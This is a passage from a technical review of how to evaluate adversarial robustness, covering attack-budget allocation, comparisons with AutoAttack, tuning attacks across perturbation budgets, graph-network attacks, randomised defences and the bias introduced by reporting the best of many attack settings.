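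The splitting badly hurt one version of Auto-PGD. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original code had an average score of 90.9%, while the version in the ART library had about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the number of random starts, which was one in the original and five in ART. Restarts usually strengthen an attack at a given ε, but here they used up queries at the first few budgets, so the attack stopped before it could try smaller ones.

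Another pair of Auto-PGD implementations scored 97.0% and 39.1% under ℓ∞ on ImageNet. The stronger one uses the DLR loss by default, while the weaker one uses cross-entropy. Cinà and colleagues point out this difference but don't test whether it explains the whole gap. An evaluator using the default settings could have got either result from nominally the same attack, depending on the implementation.

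### Dividing queries among attacks

Running a whole pool gives the lowest curve but takes too many queries for routine use. Scionis and colleagues look for a small set of runs that gets close to the frontier within a limit the evaluator chooses.

Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, though not every attack works under every norm. One is APGD-min, which they made by adding FMN's moving budget to Auto-PGD. They run each attack once in the ordinary way, once towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes and, where the attack allows it, five more times from random restarts. Each run lasts at most 500 steps, or 1,000 queries. Under ℓ∞, the pool takes about 60 runs, or 60,000 queries, per image.

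They choose from this pool with a greedy procedure, which always takes the best next step without planning ahead. It starts with no queries for any run. At each step it considers raising one run's allowance to a higher multiple of 100, and scores the change by

gain = (new average AOI − old average AOI) / (queries added).

Suppose 400 queries for one attack would raise the average AOI by 2 points, and 100 queries for another would raise it by 0.8. The procedure chooses the second option because it gains 0.8 points per 100 queries, compared with 0.5 for the first. It repeats this until it runs out of queries or no change helps. It can give queries to a restart only if the attack's ordinary run has some, and it can't give more queries to a run towards a lower-scoring wrong class than to a run towards a higher-scoring one.

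Scionis and colleagues saved the allocation at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each tier contains the one before it, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue later. The table shows the ℓ∞ tiers, including restarts and targeted runs.

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |
| APGD-min with cross-entropy | 800 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
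| APGD-min with DLR | 2,400 | 4,200 | 4,300 |

Most of the additional queries go to restarts. Under ℓ1, by contrast, FMN's ordinary run gets only 100 queries at every tier, because longer runs rarely improve on the other attacks' results.

Scionis and colleagues chose the allocation using 17 models, 12 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, then tested it on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each model. The average AOI on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points under every norm and at every tier, so the allocation had not overfitted to the first group. But both groups consist mainly of adversarially trained models, so this doesn't show how well the allocation would work on an unusual defence. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool, which contains only gradient-based attacks, can't properly test a model that obscures its gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't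 use gradients, for such models.

Scionis and colleagues ran the existing attacks in the pool with their default settings, apart from one change to PDPGD under ℓ0. The frontier therefore combines different algorithms, target classes and starting points, but not different step sizes. Varying the step sizes as well might produce smaller perturbations, which would lower the AOI of every attack.

### The comparison with AutoAttack

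AutoAttack gives no distances, so Scionis and colleagues estimated its curve. For each model, they ran AutoAttack at the standard benchmark budget and at nine others taken from percentiles of the frontier's distances, then joined the ten results with straight lines. The table shows averages over the 13 held-out models. The last two columns count the models on which the 12,000-query tier was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

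| Norm | AutoAttack's AOI | AOI, 4,000 queries | AOI, 12,000 queries | At least as strong over the curve | At least as strong at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack is within one percentage point of the frontier. At the standard budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, robust accuracy was on average 0.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under the 12,000-query tier, a difference of two images out of the 1,000 used per model.

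The ℓ∞ advantage over the whole curve is only about 0.3 points of AOI, and the method of comparison may account for some of it. Where a robustness curve flattens, a straight line between two points lies above it, which makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The pool of attacks used to compute the frontier also includes all the attacks in the new tiers but not AutoAttack, so perturbations that only AutoAttack finds don't count towards the frontier.

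The ℓ2 advantage is more convincing because it also appears at the standard budgets, where the comparison needs no interpolation. At those budgets, robust accuracy averaged 1.5 points lower under the 12,000-query tier than under AutoAttack. On one ImageNet model, it was 15.5% under the 12,000-query tier and 20.3% under AutoAttack.

Nearly all of this advantage comes from models trained against ℓ∞ attacks. On the four CIFAR-10 models trained only against ℓ2 attacks, all among the 17 used for the allocation, the two methods differed by at most 0.1 points at the standard budget. In Croce and Hein's earlier test, PGD's curve also flattened under ℓ2 on a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks. An AutoAttack result therefore needs more caution when the test norm differs from the training norm.

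The two methods also differ in how many queries they need. AutoAttack skips images that it has already broken, so under ℓ∞ at the standard budget it used from 192 to 6,691 queries per image, depending on the model. It needs about 5,000 per image when half of the images survive, so a ten-point curve on which half survive on average would take about 50,000. The largest tier produces a complete curve with at most 12,000. For a single result at 8/255, however, AutoAttack usually needs fewer queries than the largest tier and is about equally strong.

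### Rankings over the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues found the large changes in ranking under ℓ2 by running AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. But the researchers found only one pair of models that switched order above the standard ℓ∞ budget, which suggests that most of the changes happen at smaller budgets.

Which of two models is more robust can depend on the ℓ2 budget. On CIFAR-10, at the standard budget of 0.5, a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 71.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together had 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second model was more robust.

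Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) to rank models without choosing an ε. A model's DOI is the area under its curve divided by the area under the curve of a hypothetical defence that does as well on each image as the best model in the comparison. Under ℓ2, the model trained against three norms has a DOI of 60.4% and the other has 59.5%, so the 12-point difference at the standard budget almost disappears.

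Every model's curve has reached zero by the end of the range, so ranking models by DOI gives the same order as ranking them by average distance. Images that need large perturbations therefore influence the result most, even if the evaluator cares mainly about small perturbations. Scionis and colleagues similarly note that the area under the curve doesn't show whether a model is strong at small budgets or at large ones. The ranking also depends on the norm. For example, the CIFAR-10 model with the highest DOI under ℓ∞ came 16th out of 20 under ℓ2.

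The DOI rankings hardly depended on the number of queries. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the order was the same at all three tiers. This makes the 4,000-query tier useful for rejecting weak candidates early. Suppose an evaluator has tested an established model with 12,000 queries and a new one with 4,000. If the new model's curve is lower at every budget, it will stay below the established model's measured curve, because more queries can't raise it.

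Scionis and colleagues conclude that the new model in such a case is less robust at every perturbation size. This conclusion is too strong, because both curves are upper bounds on robust accuracy. A stronger attack could also lower the established model's curve, perhaps below the new model's. The early rejection is sound as a comparison under one set of attacks, but it doesn't prove which model is more robust.

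## Running the sweep with limited compute

Retuning an attack at every perturbation budget multiplies the cost of an evaluation. For a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, the number of gradient steps is

cost = budgets × settings × inputs × steps × restarts.

Suppose an evaluator tries 24 settings at each of eight budgets, with 1,000 inputs, 100 steps and five restarts. The sweep takes

8 × 24 × 1,000 × 100 × 5 = 96 million gradient steps.

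A curve with one fixed setting would take 4 million. The evaluator can reduce any of the five factors, but fewer budgets leave gaps in the curve, fewer inputs make it noisier, and fewer steps or restarts weaken the attack. The best way to save compute is to run fewer settings in full, because most of the 24 will be poor and a small test is often enough to reject them.

### Successive halving

Successive halving starts by testing every setting on a few inputs. It then drops the weaker half, doubles the number of inputs and repeats. At one budget, the rounds could go as follows, with 100 steps per run.

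| Round | Settings | Inputs | Restarts | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 50 | 1 | 120,000 |
| 2 | 12 | 100 | 1 | 120,000 |
| 3 | 6 | 200 | 1 | 120,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 400 | 1 | 120,000 |
| Full run of the winner | 1 | 1,000 | 5 | 500,000 |

This adds up to 980,000 gradient steps per budget, or about 7.8 million for all eight, a twelfth of the full sweep. If each round keeps the previous round's inputs and runs the surviving settings only on the new inputs, the total falls to 6.4 million.

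### When early elimination discards the best setting

With 50 inputs, each one counts for two percentage points, so chance has a large effect on the first round. But the best setting only has to finish in the top half, and if it narrowly misses, a setting of similar strength will usually survive.

A more serious problem is that the short test can favour different settings from the full run. Suppose the evaluator uses ten steps in the first round instead of 100. Ten steps of ε/25 cover only 0.4ε, so the attack can't reach the edge of the region, while ten steps of ε/4 cover 2.5ε. The evaluator will probably reject ε/25 in the first round, even if it would have been the best step size with 100 steps. The worked sweep therefore uses 100 steps in every round and saves compute by using fewer inputs and restarts.

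Using fewer restarts carries a similar risk. If setting A always breaks the same 40% of inputs, and each run of setting B has a 15% chance of breaking any given input, A wins by 40% to 15% with one start. With five starts, B wins because it breaks 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. The evaluator can guard against this by giving each of the last three settings five restarts in round 4. This adds 3.8 million gradient steps over eight budgets, but the sweep still uses about an eighth of the original 96 million.

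### Choosing which settings to try

Successive halving divides compute among settings that are already on a list. The evaluator still has to draw up the list.

**Grid search** tries every combination of a few chosen values. Six step sizes, two loss functions, and momentum on or off give 24 settings. The results are easy to report and reproduce, but each additional two-way choice doubles the number of settings. The grid also tests only six step sizes, four times each.

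**Random search** draws each value at random from a range. With 24 trials, it tests 24 different step sizes, which helps if step size matters much more than the other choices. The chance that at least one trial falls among the best 10% of combinations is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or 92%, however many settings there are to choose. Drawing step sizes on a logarithmic scale is sensible because it gives the range from ε/100 to ε/10 about as many trials as the range from ε/10 to ε.

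**Bayesian search** uses earlier trials to choose the next one. A common version fits a statistical model that predicts the result of each untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. It then picks the setting with the largest expected improvement:

expected improvement = average of max(0, best result so far − predicted result),

where lower results are better. Suppose the best setting so far fools the model with a median perturbation of 12.3 levels. For one untried setting the model predicts 12.2 levels with a standard deviation of 0.1, and for another it predicts 12.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The expected improvements are about 0.11 and 0.19 levels, so the search tries the second setting, although its predicted result is worse. Bayesian search often needs fewer trials than random search, but it is harder to run in parallel because each choice depends on earlier results.

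### Reusing results from one budget to the next

The evaluator can also save compute by running the attacks from the smallest budget to the largest. A perturbation that fools the model at ε = 4/255 is still within a budget of 8/255, so an input broken at one budget counts as broken at every larger one, and later runs can skip it.

Suppose a model classifies 85% of inputs correctly without an attack, and its robust accuracy is 80%, 74%, 62%, 42%, 27%, 17% and 5% at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 24 levels. The full runs at those budgets and at 32 levels start with 850, 800, 740, 620, 420, 270, 170 and 50 inputs. The total is 3,920 inputs instead of 8,000, so the full runs take about 2 million gradient steps instead of 4 million, and the whole sweep takes 5.8 million. Skipping the remaining restarts once an input breaks saves more steps.

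Carrying successes upwards makes the curve more accurate, but it also means that measured robust accuracy can never rise with ε. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to check that attack success grows with the budget, and a carried curve passes this check even if the attack at large budgets is badly tuned. The evaluator should therefore also test each budget's chosen setting on a common sample of inputs, without carrying successes over. If the model is randomised, the evaluator should also retest each perturbation before carrying it upwards.

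Dropping inputs that have already been broken can change which setting performs best. The setting that breaks the most remaining inputs may not be the one that would break the most of the full set. Tuning on the remaining inputs suits an evaluator who wants the lowest combined curve, but finding the best single setting at each budget requires tuning on all the inputs.

If the evaluator writes step sizes as multiples of ε, the same list works at every budget. The evaluator can use the reach condition to shorten this list before running any attacks. For example, with a random start, 100 steps of less than ε/50 each can't cross the whole region.

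The evaluator can also tune at a few anchor budgets, such as 1/255, 8/255 and 32/255. At each of the five budgets in between, the evaluator compares only the best settings from the two nearest anchors, using 400 inputs and one start. Tuning at the anchors takes 1.44 million gradient steps, the five comparisons take 0.4 million, and full runs on surviving inputs take 2 million. The sweep therefore takes about 3.8 million steps, slightly fewer than computing a curve with one fixed setting on all the inputs.

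Anchors work if the best multiple of ε changes gradually between them. They are least reliable where the curve falls steeply. In Croce and Hein's MNIST test, for example, restarts mattered far more at ε = 0.35 than at 0.30, so an anchor at 0.30 would have been a poor guide to the larger budget.

### Searching for a sequence of attacks

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes Adaptive AutoAttack, a tool that combines Bayesian search with successive halving and drops broken inputs. Liu and colleagues later gave their own attack almost the same name. The tool by Yao, Bielik and colleagues automates part of designing an adaptive attack, which Tramèr and colleagues did by hand.

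The tool first looks for a version of the model that is easier to attack. It tries removing layers and replacing operations that have no useful gradient with smooth approximations, and runs Auto-PGD on each version. A perturbation counts only if it also fools the original model. The tool then builds a sequence of attacks greedily, repeating these steps for each one:

1. Draw 100 inputs that the sequence has not yet broken.
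2. Test 64 candidates on them. Each candidate combines one of eight attack algorithms with a loss function and settings. For PGD, the settings include 20 to 200 steps and a step size from ε/1000 to ε. A Bayesian method chooses the candidates, and the average loss separates those that break equally many inputs.
3. Keep the best 16 and test them on 200 inputs, then keep the best four and test them on 400.
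4. Add the winner to the sequence and drop every input that it breaks.

Because the tool keeps a quarter of the candidates while doubling the inputs, each round costs half as much as the one before. All the rounds together therefore cost less than twice the first. Let m be the number of attacks in the sequence, N the number of inputs in the full test, k the number of candidates, n the initial number of inputs, and T the time limit for one attack on one input. Yao and colleagues derive two bounds:

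attack time ≤ m · N · T

search time ≤ 2 · m · n · k · T.

With three attacks, 10,000 inputs, 64 candidates and 100 initial inputs, the final attacks take at most 30,000T and the search takes at most 38,400T, about 1.3 times the limit for the attacks. The final attacks usually finished well within their limit, so the search took longer than the attacks in all but one run.

Yao and colleagues tested 24 CIFAR-10 defences at 4/255 or at budgets close to 8/255. The table shows robust accuracy and times in minutes for three of them.

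| Defence and search | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Accuracy, searched attacks | Time, AutoAttack | Time, searched attacks | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62.80% | 62.79% | 818 | 226 | 761 |
| Rejection of suspicious inputs, three attacks | 77.64% | 39.54% | 101 | 108 | 296 |
| Same defence, eight attacks | 77.64% | 26.87% | 101 | 205 | 659 |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, usual time limit | 64.91% | 63.56% | 157 | 100 | 179 |
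| Same defence, 30-second limit | 64.91% | 17.70% | 157 | 2,280 | 1,548 |

On ten of the 24 defences, the attacks found by search lowered robust accuracy by at least 3 points more than AutoAttack did, and by as much as 50.8 points more. On the other 14, the two results were within 0.7 points. The difference was at most 0.08 points on the five models that Yao and colleagues took from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, all adversarially trained. A compute-heavy search is therefore most worthwhile for an unusual defence.

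The k-Winners-Take-All result shows that a strict elimination rule can make a model look much more robust than it is. The tool usually rejected any candidate attack that took longer than 0.5 to 3 seconds per input, depending on the size of the model. Under that limit, the search improved on AutoAttack by only 1.35 points, which an evaluator could have taken as confirmation that the model was robust. Raising the limit to 30 seconds lowered robust accuracy by another 46 points.

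Yao and colleagues say their attacks were typically twice as fast as AutoAttack's on the 14 defences where the two were about equally strong. That comparison excludes search time, but with it included, their tool took longer than AutoAttack on every model. An evaluator could shorten the search, since halving its time weakened the attacks by at most 0.4 points.

Part of the gain came from settings alone. On the models tested at 4/255, Yao and colleagues compared four older attacks, including PGD and FGSM, with both default and searched settings. The best searched configuration was 5.5% stronger on average than the best of the four defaults.

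Most of the defences appear at only one budget, so these results don't show whether the best sequence changes with ε. A curve with eight points would need eight searches, or a few searches at anchor budgets.

### Tuning an attack that covers every budget

Tuning a minimum-norm attack takes less compute because every trial produces a whole robustness curve. Floris, Mura and colleagues applied this idea to FMN in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023). They tuned the numerical settings of every combination of two loss functions, two optimisers and four step-size schedules. To stop weak trials early, they used ASHA, a form of successive halving designed for many parallel trials. They tuned on 100 CIFAR-10 images and tested on another 1,000, which helps to avoid overstating the attack's strength.

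Floris and colleagues compared tuned combinations of loss, optimiser and schedule on nine robust models to choose two for the final test. The loss function mattered most. At 8/255, average robust accuracy was between 64% and 68% with the margin loss, whatever the optimiser or schedule, but between 83% and 96% with cross-entropy.

In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) extended the search to three loss functions by adding DLR, the loss from AutoAttack. They used three optimisers, with a choice of two schedules only for plain gradient descent, which gave 12 combinations of loss, optimiser and schedule. For each combination they ran 32 trials, the first eight spread evenly over the search space and the other 24 chosen by Bayesian search. They aimed to minimise the median perturbation, which is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half of the images.

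Each trial ran on a batch of 128 images for 200 steps. Tuning all 12 combinations on one model therefore took

12 × 32 × 128 × 200 = 9.8 million gradient steps.

This takes about as much compute as the eight-budget PGD sweep with successive halving. Tuning used 4,096 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet images, and the final tests used a separate 1,000 images from each dataset.

The tuned attack beat FMN's default version on all 12 models that Mura and colleagues tested, with robust accuracy 1.9 to 3.9 points lower at the standard budget. These results use the best of the top three combinations for each of the nine CIFAR-10 models and the top combination for each of the three ImageNet models.

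The advantage over Auto-PGD is less certain. Mura and colleagues report lower robust accuracy than Auto-PGD on 10 of the 12 models, but on CIFAR-10 they used the test images to pick the best of three combinations. The combination that ranked first in tuning beat the better of two Auto-PGD versions on seven models, tied on one and lost on four.

Once tuned, the attack was also faster in their comparison. It took about five seconds on a batch of 128 images, compared with 18 to 20 seconds for Auto-PGD with a five-step binary search over ε. These times exclude the tuning, which took about 263 seconds for each combination, so tuning one combination saves time only if the evaluator then attacks more than about 2,400 images.

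Choosing settings by median perturbation gives an evaluator one setting for every budget, and it may not be the strongest at the budget that matters. On one CIFAR-10 model, the combination with the smallest median, about 12.3 levels, left 72.4% robust accuracy at eight levels, while the combination that ranked third left 71.7%. That difference is seven images in 1,000 and may be due to chance. Still, if all the trials use the same images, the evaluator can use the recorded distances to find the strongest setting at each ε without running more attacks.

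The search range also appears to have been too narrow. Five of the 27 top-three settings for CIFAR-10 had an initial step of 8/255, the smallest value allowed. When the best settings are at the edge of a range, better values may lie outside it, so the evaluator should widen the range and search again.

Tuning results may not carry over to a new version of the same attack. In the 2023 comparison, FMN with gradient descent, a cosine schedule and cross-entropy left 86% robust accuracy on one model. In 2024 the same combination left 65.8% on that model and ranked second of the 12. The newer version of FMN moves every pixel value by the same amount at each step, while the older one scaled the gradient by its length. This may explain the improvement, although the search method and the images also differed.

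### Envelopes on graph networks

Researchers already use envelopes to test graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers connected by citations. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) tests seven defences against attackers who add or remove links. The perturbation budget is the number of links the attacker may change. A budget of 1% allows about 50 changes in Cora ML, a dataset of 2,485 papers and 5,069 links.

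For each budget up to 15%, Mujkanovic and colleagues took whichever attempt at that budget or a smaller one left the lowest accuracy.

| Link budget | Accuracy under attack A | Accuracy under attack B | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 76% | 76% |
| 2% | 71% | 73% | 71% |
| 5% | 66% | 64% | 64% |
| 10% | 67% | 65% | 64% |

Both attacks do worse at a 10% budget than at 5%. An attacker allowed to change 10% of the links can choose to change only 5%, so the envelope stays at 64%.

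When the attack targets the whole test set, all the nodes share one altered graph, so the evaluator can't choose a different attack for each node. If attack A's graph causes one group of nodes to be misclassified and attack B's graph does the same to another group, a single graph that does both may not exist, and counting both groups would overstate the attack's strength. Choosing an attack for each node is valid when each attack targets a single node, because every node then has its own altered graph.

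A single run of a greedy graph attack can cover many budgets, because the attack changes one link at a time and never reverses a change. On Cora ML, a run of 760 changes covers every budget up to 15%, and its first 50 changes form the 1% attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that greedy attacks tend to be weaker. PGD can revise its earlier choices, but it needs a separate run for each budget.

The number of attacks the envelope needs depends on whether the attacker alters the graph before or after training. PGD almost always gave the strongest result for changes made after training, so an evaluator with little compute could reasonably run PGD alone in that setting. For changes made before training, the strongest results came from the greedy method Metattack, a version of PGD that computes gradients through the training process, or both.

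Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested the graphs that made up each defence's envelope on all the other defences. This required no new search for perturbations but usually lowered the envelopes only slightly. To decide where to end the curve, they used a model that ignores links. Once the attacked network is less accurate than that model, discarding the links would be a better defence, and larger budgets add little to the comparison.

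On average, their attacks lowered the area under the curve by 40% compared with attacks designed for an undefended network. Most of this gain probably comes from fitting the attacks to each defence, since their baseline for whole-graph attacks also used the strongest of several attacks at each budget.

Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* that the strongest attack can change with the perturbation budget. Graph transformers let every node draw information from every other node, and some of their components have no usable gradient with respect to the links. Foth and colleagues replaced these components with smooth approximations so that they could run a gradient attack. They tested five architectures and plotted the strongest of nine attacks at each budget.

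On CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs with about 117 nodes each, the gradient attack was the strongest against every model at all but the smallest budgets. An evaluator who chose one attack at a large budget and used it for every budget would have overestimated robustness at the smallest ones.

In a separate test on single nodes, Foth and colleagues compared their attack with Nettack, an older greedy method that plans its changes on a simpler model. With budgets of about four or ten links, their attack was much stronger on all the architectures. The ranking changed with larger budgets, where their attack stayed ahead on two architectures while Nettack did well on two others.

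Foth and colleagues gave a random search the same number of model evaluations as the gradient attack, so that comparison reflects search quality rather than compute. But they used default values for most of the gradient attack's settings instead of tuning them at each perturbation budget, so some of the changes in ranking may come from settings that suit certain budgets better than others.

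## When picking the best result overstates the attack

If an evaluator tries 40 settings and reports the best result, that result may be due to luck. But if the classifier is deterministic, each success still proves that the input is vulnerable, because a perturbation that fools the model once will fool it every time.

This holds even when the evaluator tunes on the test inputs themselves. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, searched small slices of the input space around images for a k-Winners-Take-All model, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. PGD with one start found 63% of the images that any of their methods could break. Ten starts found 86%, twenty found 91%, and a brute-force grid search found 95%. None of this increase is selection bias, because the extra images were already vulnerable and the single run missed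 them.

If the best of 40 settings breaks 56% of the test inputs, it probably came out ahead partly because those inputs happened to suit it, and it will tend to break fewer than 56% of new ones. Per-example selection avoids this problem if the list of settings is fixed in advance. It treats the whole list as a single attack instead of picking one setting, so its success rate on the test inputs is a fair estimate of its success rate on new ones.

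### Randomised defences

A model with random components can misclassify an input by chance. If it is right with probability p on each independent attempt, it is right on all N attempts with probability pᴺ. For p = 95% and N = 40, this is 13%. An evaluator who tries 40 settings and counts any single error as a success will report a successful attack 87% of the time, even if none of the settings made an error more likely.

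Whether 87% overstates the attack depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. For an attacker with one attempt, the correct figure is 5%. Lucas and colleagues consider an attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly and needs only one error, and for that attacker 87% is correct. They compared randomised smoothing with a deterministic version that reuses the same noise for every prediction. The randomised version was less robust to repeated attempts at every number of noisy copies they tried.

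In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) measured an attack's success on a single attempt. Their defence chooses between two classifiers at random, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. They know these probabilities, so they can calculate the expected accuracy exactly. A perturbation that fools only the second classifier counts as 20% of a success. Suppose 40 settings each produce such a perturbation. An evaluator who runs the model once on each will almost certainly see at least one error and record a full success, but the exact calculation still gives 20%.

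Pinot and colleagues prove, under their assumptions about the attacker, that some random mixture beats any given deterministic classifier, while Lucas and colleagues advise against randomness wherever possible. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from the difference between measuring expected accuracy and measuring survival over repeated attempts. An image that a model classifies correctly 80% of the time counts as 0.8 of a correct answer in expected accuracy, but it survives ten attempts only 11% of the time.

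When the exact weights are unknown, the evaluator can run the model many times on the chosen perturbation and report the average. Carlini and colleagues add a check for the opposite error, a badly run attack. The evaluator fixes the randomness and confirms that the attack succeeds, then gradually restores it and confirms that the success rate falls.

### Automatic judges

Researchers who test language models often use another language model, called a judge, to decide whether an answer is harmful. With more tries, the judge is more likely to flag at least one harmless answer by mistake. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 55% chance of flagging at least one of 40 harmless answers.

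*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that human labellers rated only 1,437 (22%) of 6,642 answers as harmful, although one automatic judge had flagged all of them. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, as its counts show.) Some of the answers came from Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and so gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. This was an unusually hard test because one judge had already flagged every answer in the subset, but these are also the answers that an evaluator who keeps the best result will report.

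Some attacks use a judge's score to guide their search, which may steer them towards answers that the judge scores wrongly. Selecting answers with a separate model helps only if its errors differ from the judge's. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined an earlier study in which one model picked the most promising of 392 answers and another judged it. In their rerun, selecting with the separate model gave a success rate only modestly lower than selecting with the judge did. But the earlier study had trained both models the same way, on different examples from the same source, so they may well share errors.

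### One perturbation for many inputs

Some attacks add the same perturbation to every image. An evaluator might train 40 of these universal perturbations and report the one that fools the most test images. That perturbation does fool those images, but it will probably fool a smaller share of new ones. The evaluator also can't combine the successes of all 40 if the attacker has to choose one perturbation before seeing the image.

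The same problem arises with an adversary that learns a strategy and then uses it in many situations. If those situations are partly random, even a rerun on the same task will give a different score.

### How large the bias can be

Suppose 40 settings are all equally good, with a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator scores each on 300 cases with independent noise. The standard error of each score is

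√(0.5 × 0.5 / 300) = 2.9 percentage points.

If 40 scores are independent and normally distributed around the same true success rate, the highest is on average 2.16 standard errors above that rate. With a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, the best score is about 2.16 × 2.9 = 6.2 points too high, so the evaluator reports about 56% for a setting that succeeds half the time.

| Equally good settings | Bias with 100 cases | Bias with 300 cases | Bias with 1,000 cases |
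|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 points | 3.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 40 | 10.8 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 13.7 | 7.9 | 4.3 |

The bias from picking the best result grows slowly with the number of settings and shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. It is largest when the settings are about equally good. If one of the 40 settings were 15 points better than the rest, it would win nearly every time and its score would be almost unbiased.

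Tuning at every budget makes the problem worse because each choice uses less data. Suppose the evaluator scores the same 40 settings at eight budgets, with 300 independent cases at each, and every setting has a true success rate of 50% at every budget. Choosing one setting by its average over all eight budgets overstates the success rate by an expected 2.2 points, while choosing separately at each budget overstates it by 6.2. Tuning per budget therefore appears to gain 4 points, even though all the settings are equally good.

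*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar effect for agents that learn by trial and error. With ten or fewer runs per setting, the bias from tuning separately for each task was several times larger than the bias from choosing one setting for all tasks.

### Why shared test cases help

The calculation above assumes that the 40 scores vary independently, but evaluators usually test every setting on the same cases, and similar settings tend to succeed on the same ones. If the sample happens to contain many easy cases, all the scores rise together without favoring any setting. A setting can come out ahead by luck only because of cases where some settings succeed and others fail.

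Suppose each setting has a 50% success rate and any two settings give the same result on 87.5% of cases. Their results then have a correlation of 0.75, which multiplies the bias by √(1 − 0.75), or one half. The best of 40 scores is about 3.1 points too high, instead of 6.2 if the results were uncorrelated.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) proved a general result of this kind for classifiers. For k independently chosen models and n test cases, the usual theory limits the largest error to the order of √(log k / n). They proved tighter limits for models that make similar mistakes. Among the 66 ImageNet models they sampled, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Models from a large random search over training settings were also highly similar.

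The same reasoning applies to attack settings, with "the attack succeeds" in place of "the model is wrong", but it covers only the noise from the choice of cases. If the judge makes random errors or the defence draws new noise on every run, testing every setting on the same cases does not change the bias from those sources.

Bayesian search can also overfit faster than a fixed grid because it uses earlier results on the same cases to choose the next setting. Mania and colleagues give a worst-case error of order √(k/n) for this kind of adaptive choice, although similarity reduces this error too.

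### The lowest reward among hundreds of adversaries

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked agents that control simulated robots. Their adversary is a neural network trained to minimize the agent's total reward by changing what the agent observes, within an ℓ∞ budget. For each agent, they trained about 100 to 200 adversaries with different learning rates and other training settings. They measured the agent's average reward over 50 episodes against each adversary and reported the lowest average, but didn't describe a fresh run of that adversary.

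Selection can't explain the largest effects. An ordinary agent controlling a four-legged robot earned an average reward of 5,687 without an attack, 268 under the strongest older attack and −872 under the learned adversary. The last figure has a standard deviation of 436 across 50 episodes, so its standard error is 436/√50, or about 62. If 150 equally strong adversaries all had that standard error, picking the lowest average would have lowered the result by about 2.65 × 62, or 160 points, much less than the 1,140-point gap between the two attacks.

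The comparison is much weaker for a robustly trained agent controlling a one-legged robot. The agent scored 1,076 under the learned adversary and 1,130 under the strongest older attack. With a standard deviation of 791, the same calculation gives a possible bias of about 300 points, more than five times the 54-point difference.

Zhang and colleagues were more careful in choosing the agents. For each training method, they trained 21 agents, ranked them using four of the older attacks, and reported the one with median robustness. A method is therefore unlikely to look good because of one lucky agent.

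They write that the strongest adversary determines an agent's true robustness. The lowest measured reward may make the winning adversary look stronger than it is, and so understate the agent's robustness. But training may also have missed a stronger adversary, in which case the agent is less robust than it appears. Evaluating the winning adversary again would correct only the first error.

### Separate cases and fresh runs

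The simplest remedy is to choose a setting on one group of cases and measure it on another. In the example with 40 equally good settings, the chosen setting would score about 56% on the tuning cases and about 50% on the new ones.

If the noise comes from the runs themselves, the evaluator can instead rerun the winning setting and report only the new results. *An Empirical Comparison of Off-policy Prediction Learning Algorithms on the Collision Task* (2021) describes this procedure for learning algorithms, with 50 runs of every setting and then 50 new runs of each winner. In the paper's example, the new errors didn't differ significantly from the old ones, so selection had caused little bias there.

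*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends tuning on several random seeds and testing on different ones. It also warns against comparing a new method's tuning scores with other methods' test scores. An attack can likewise look stronger than its rivals if its score comes from tuning runs and theirs come from test runs.

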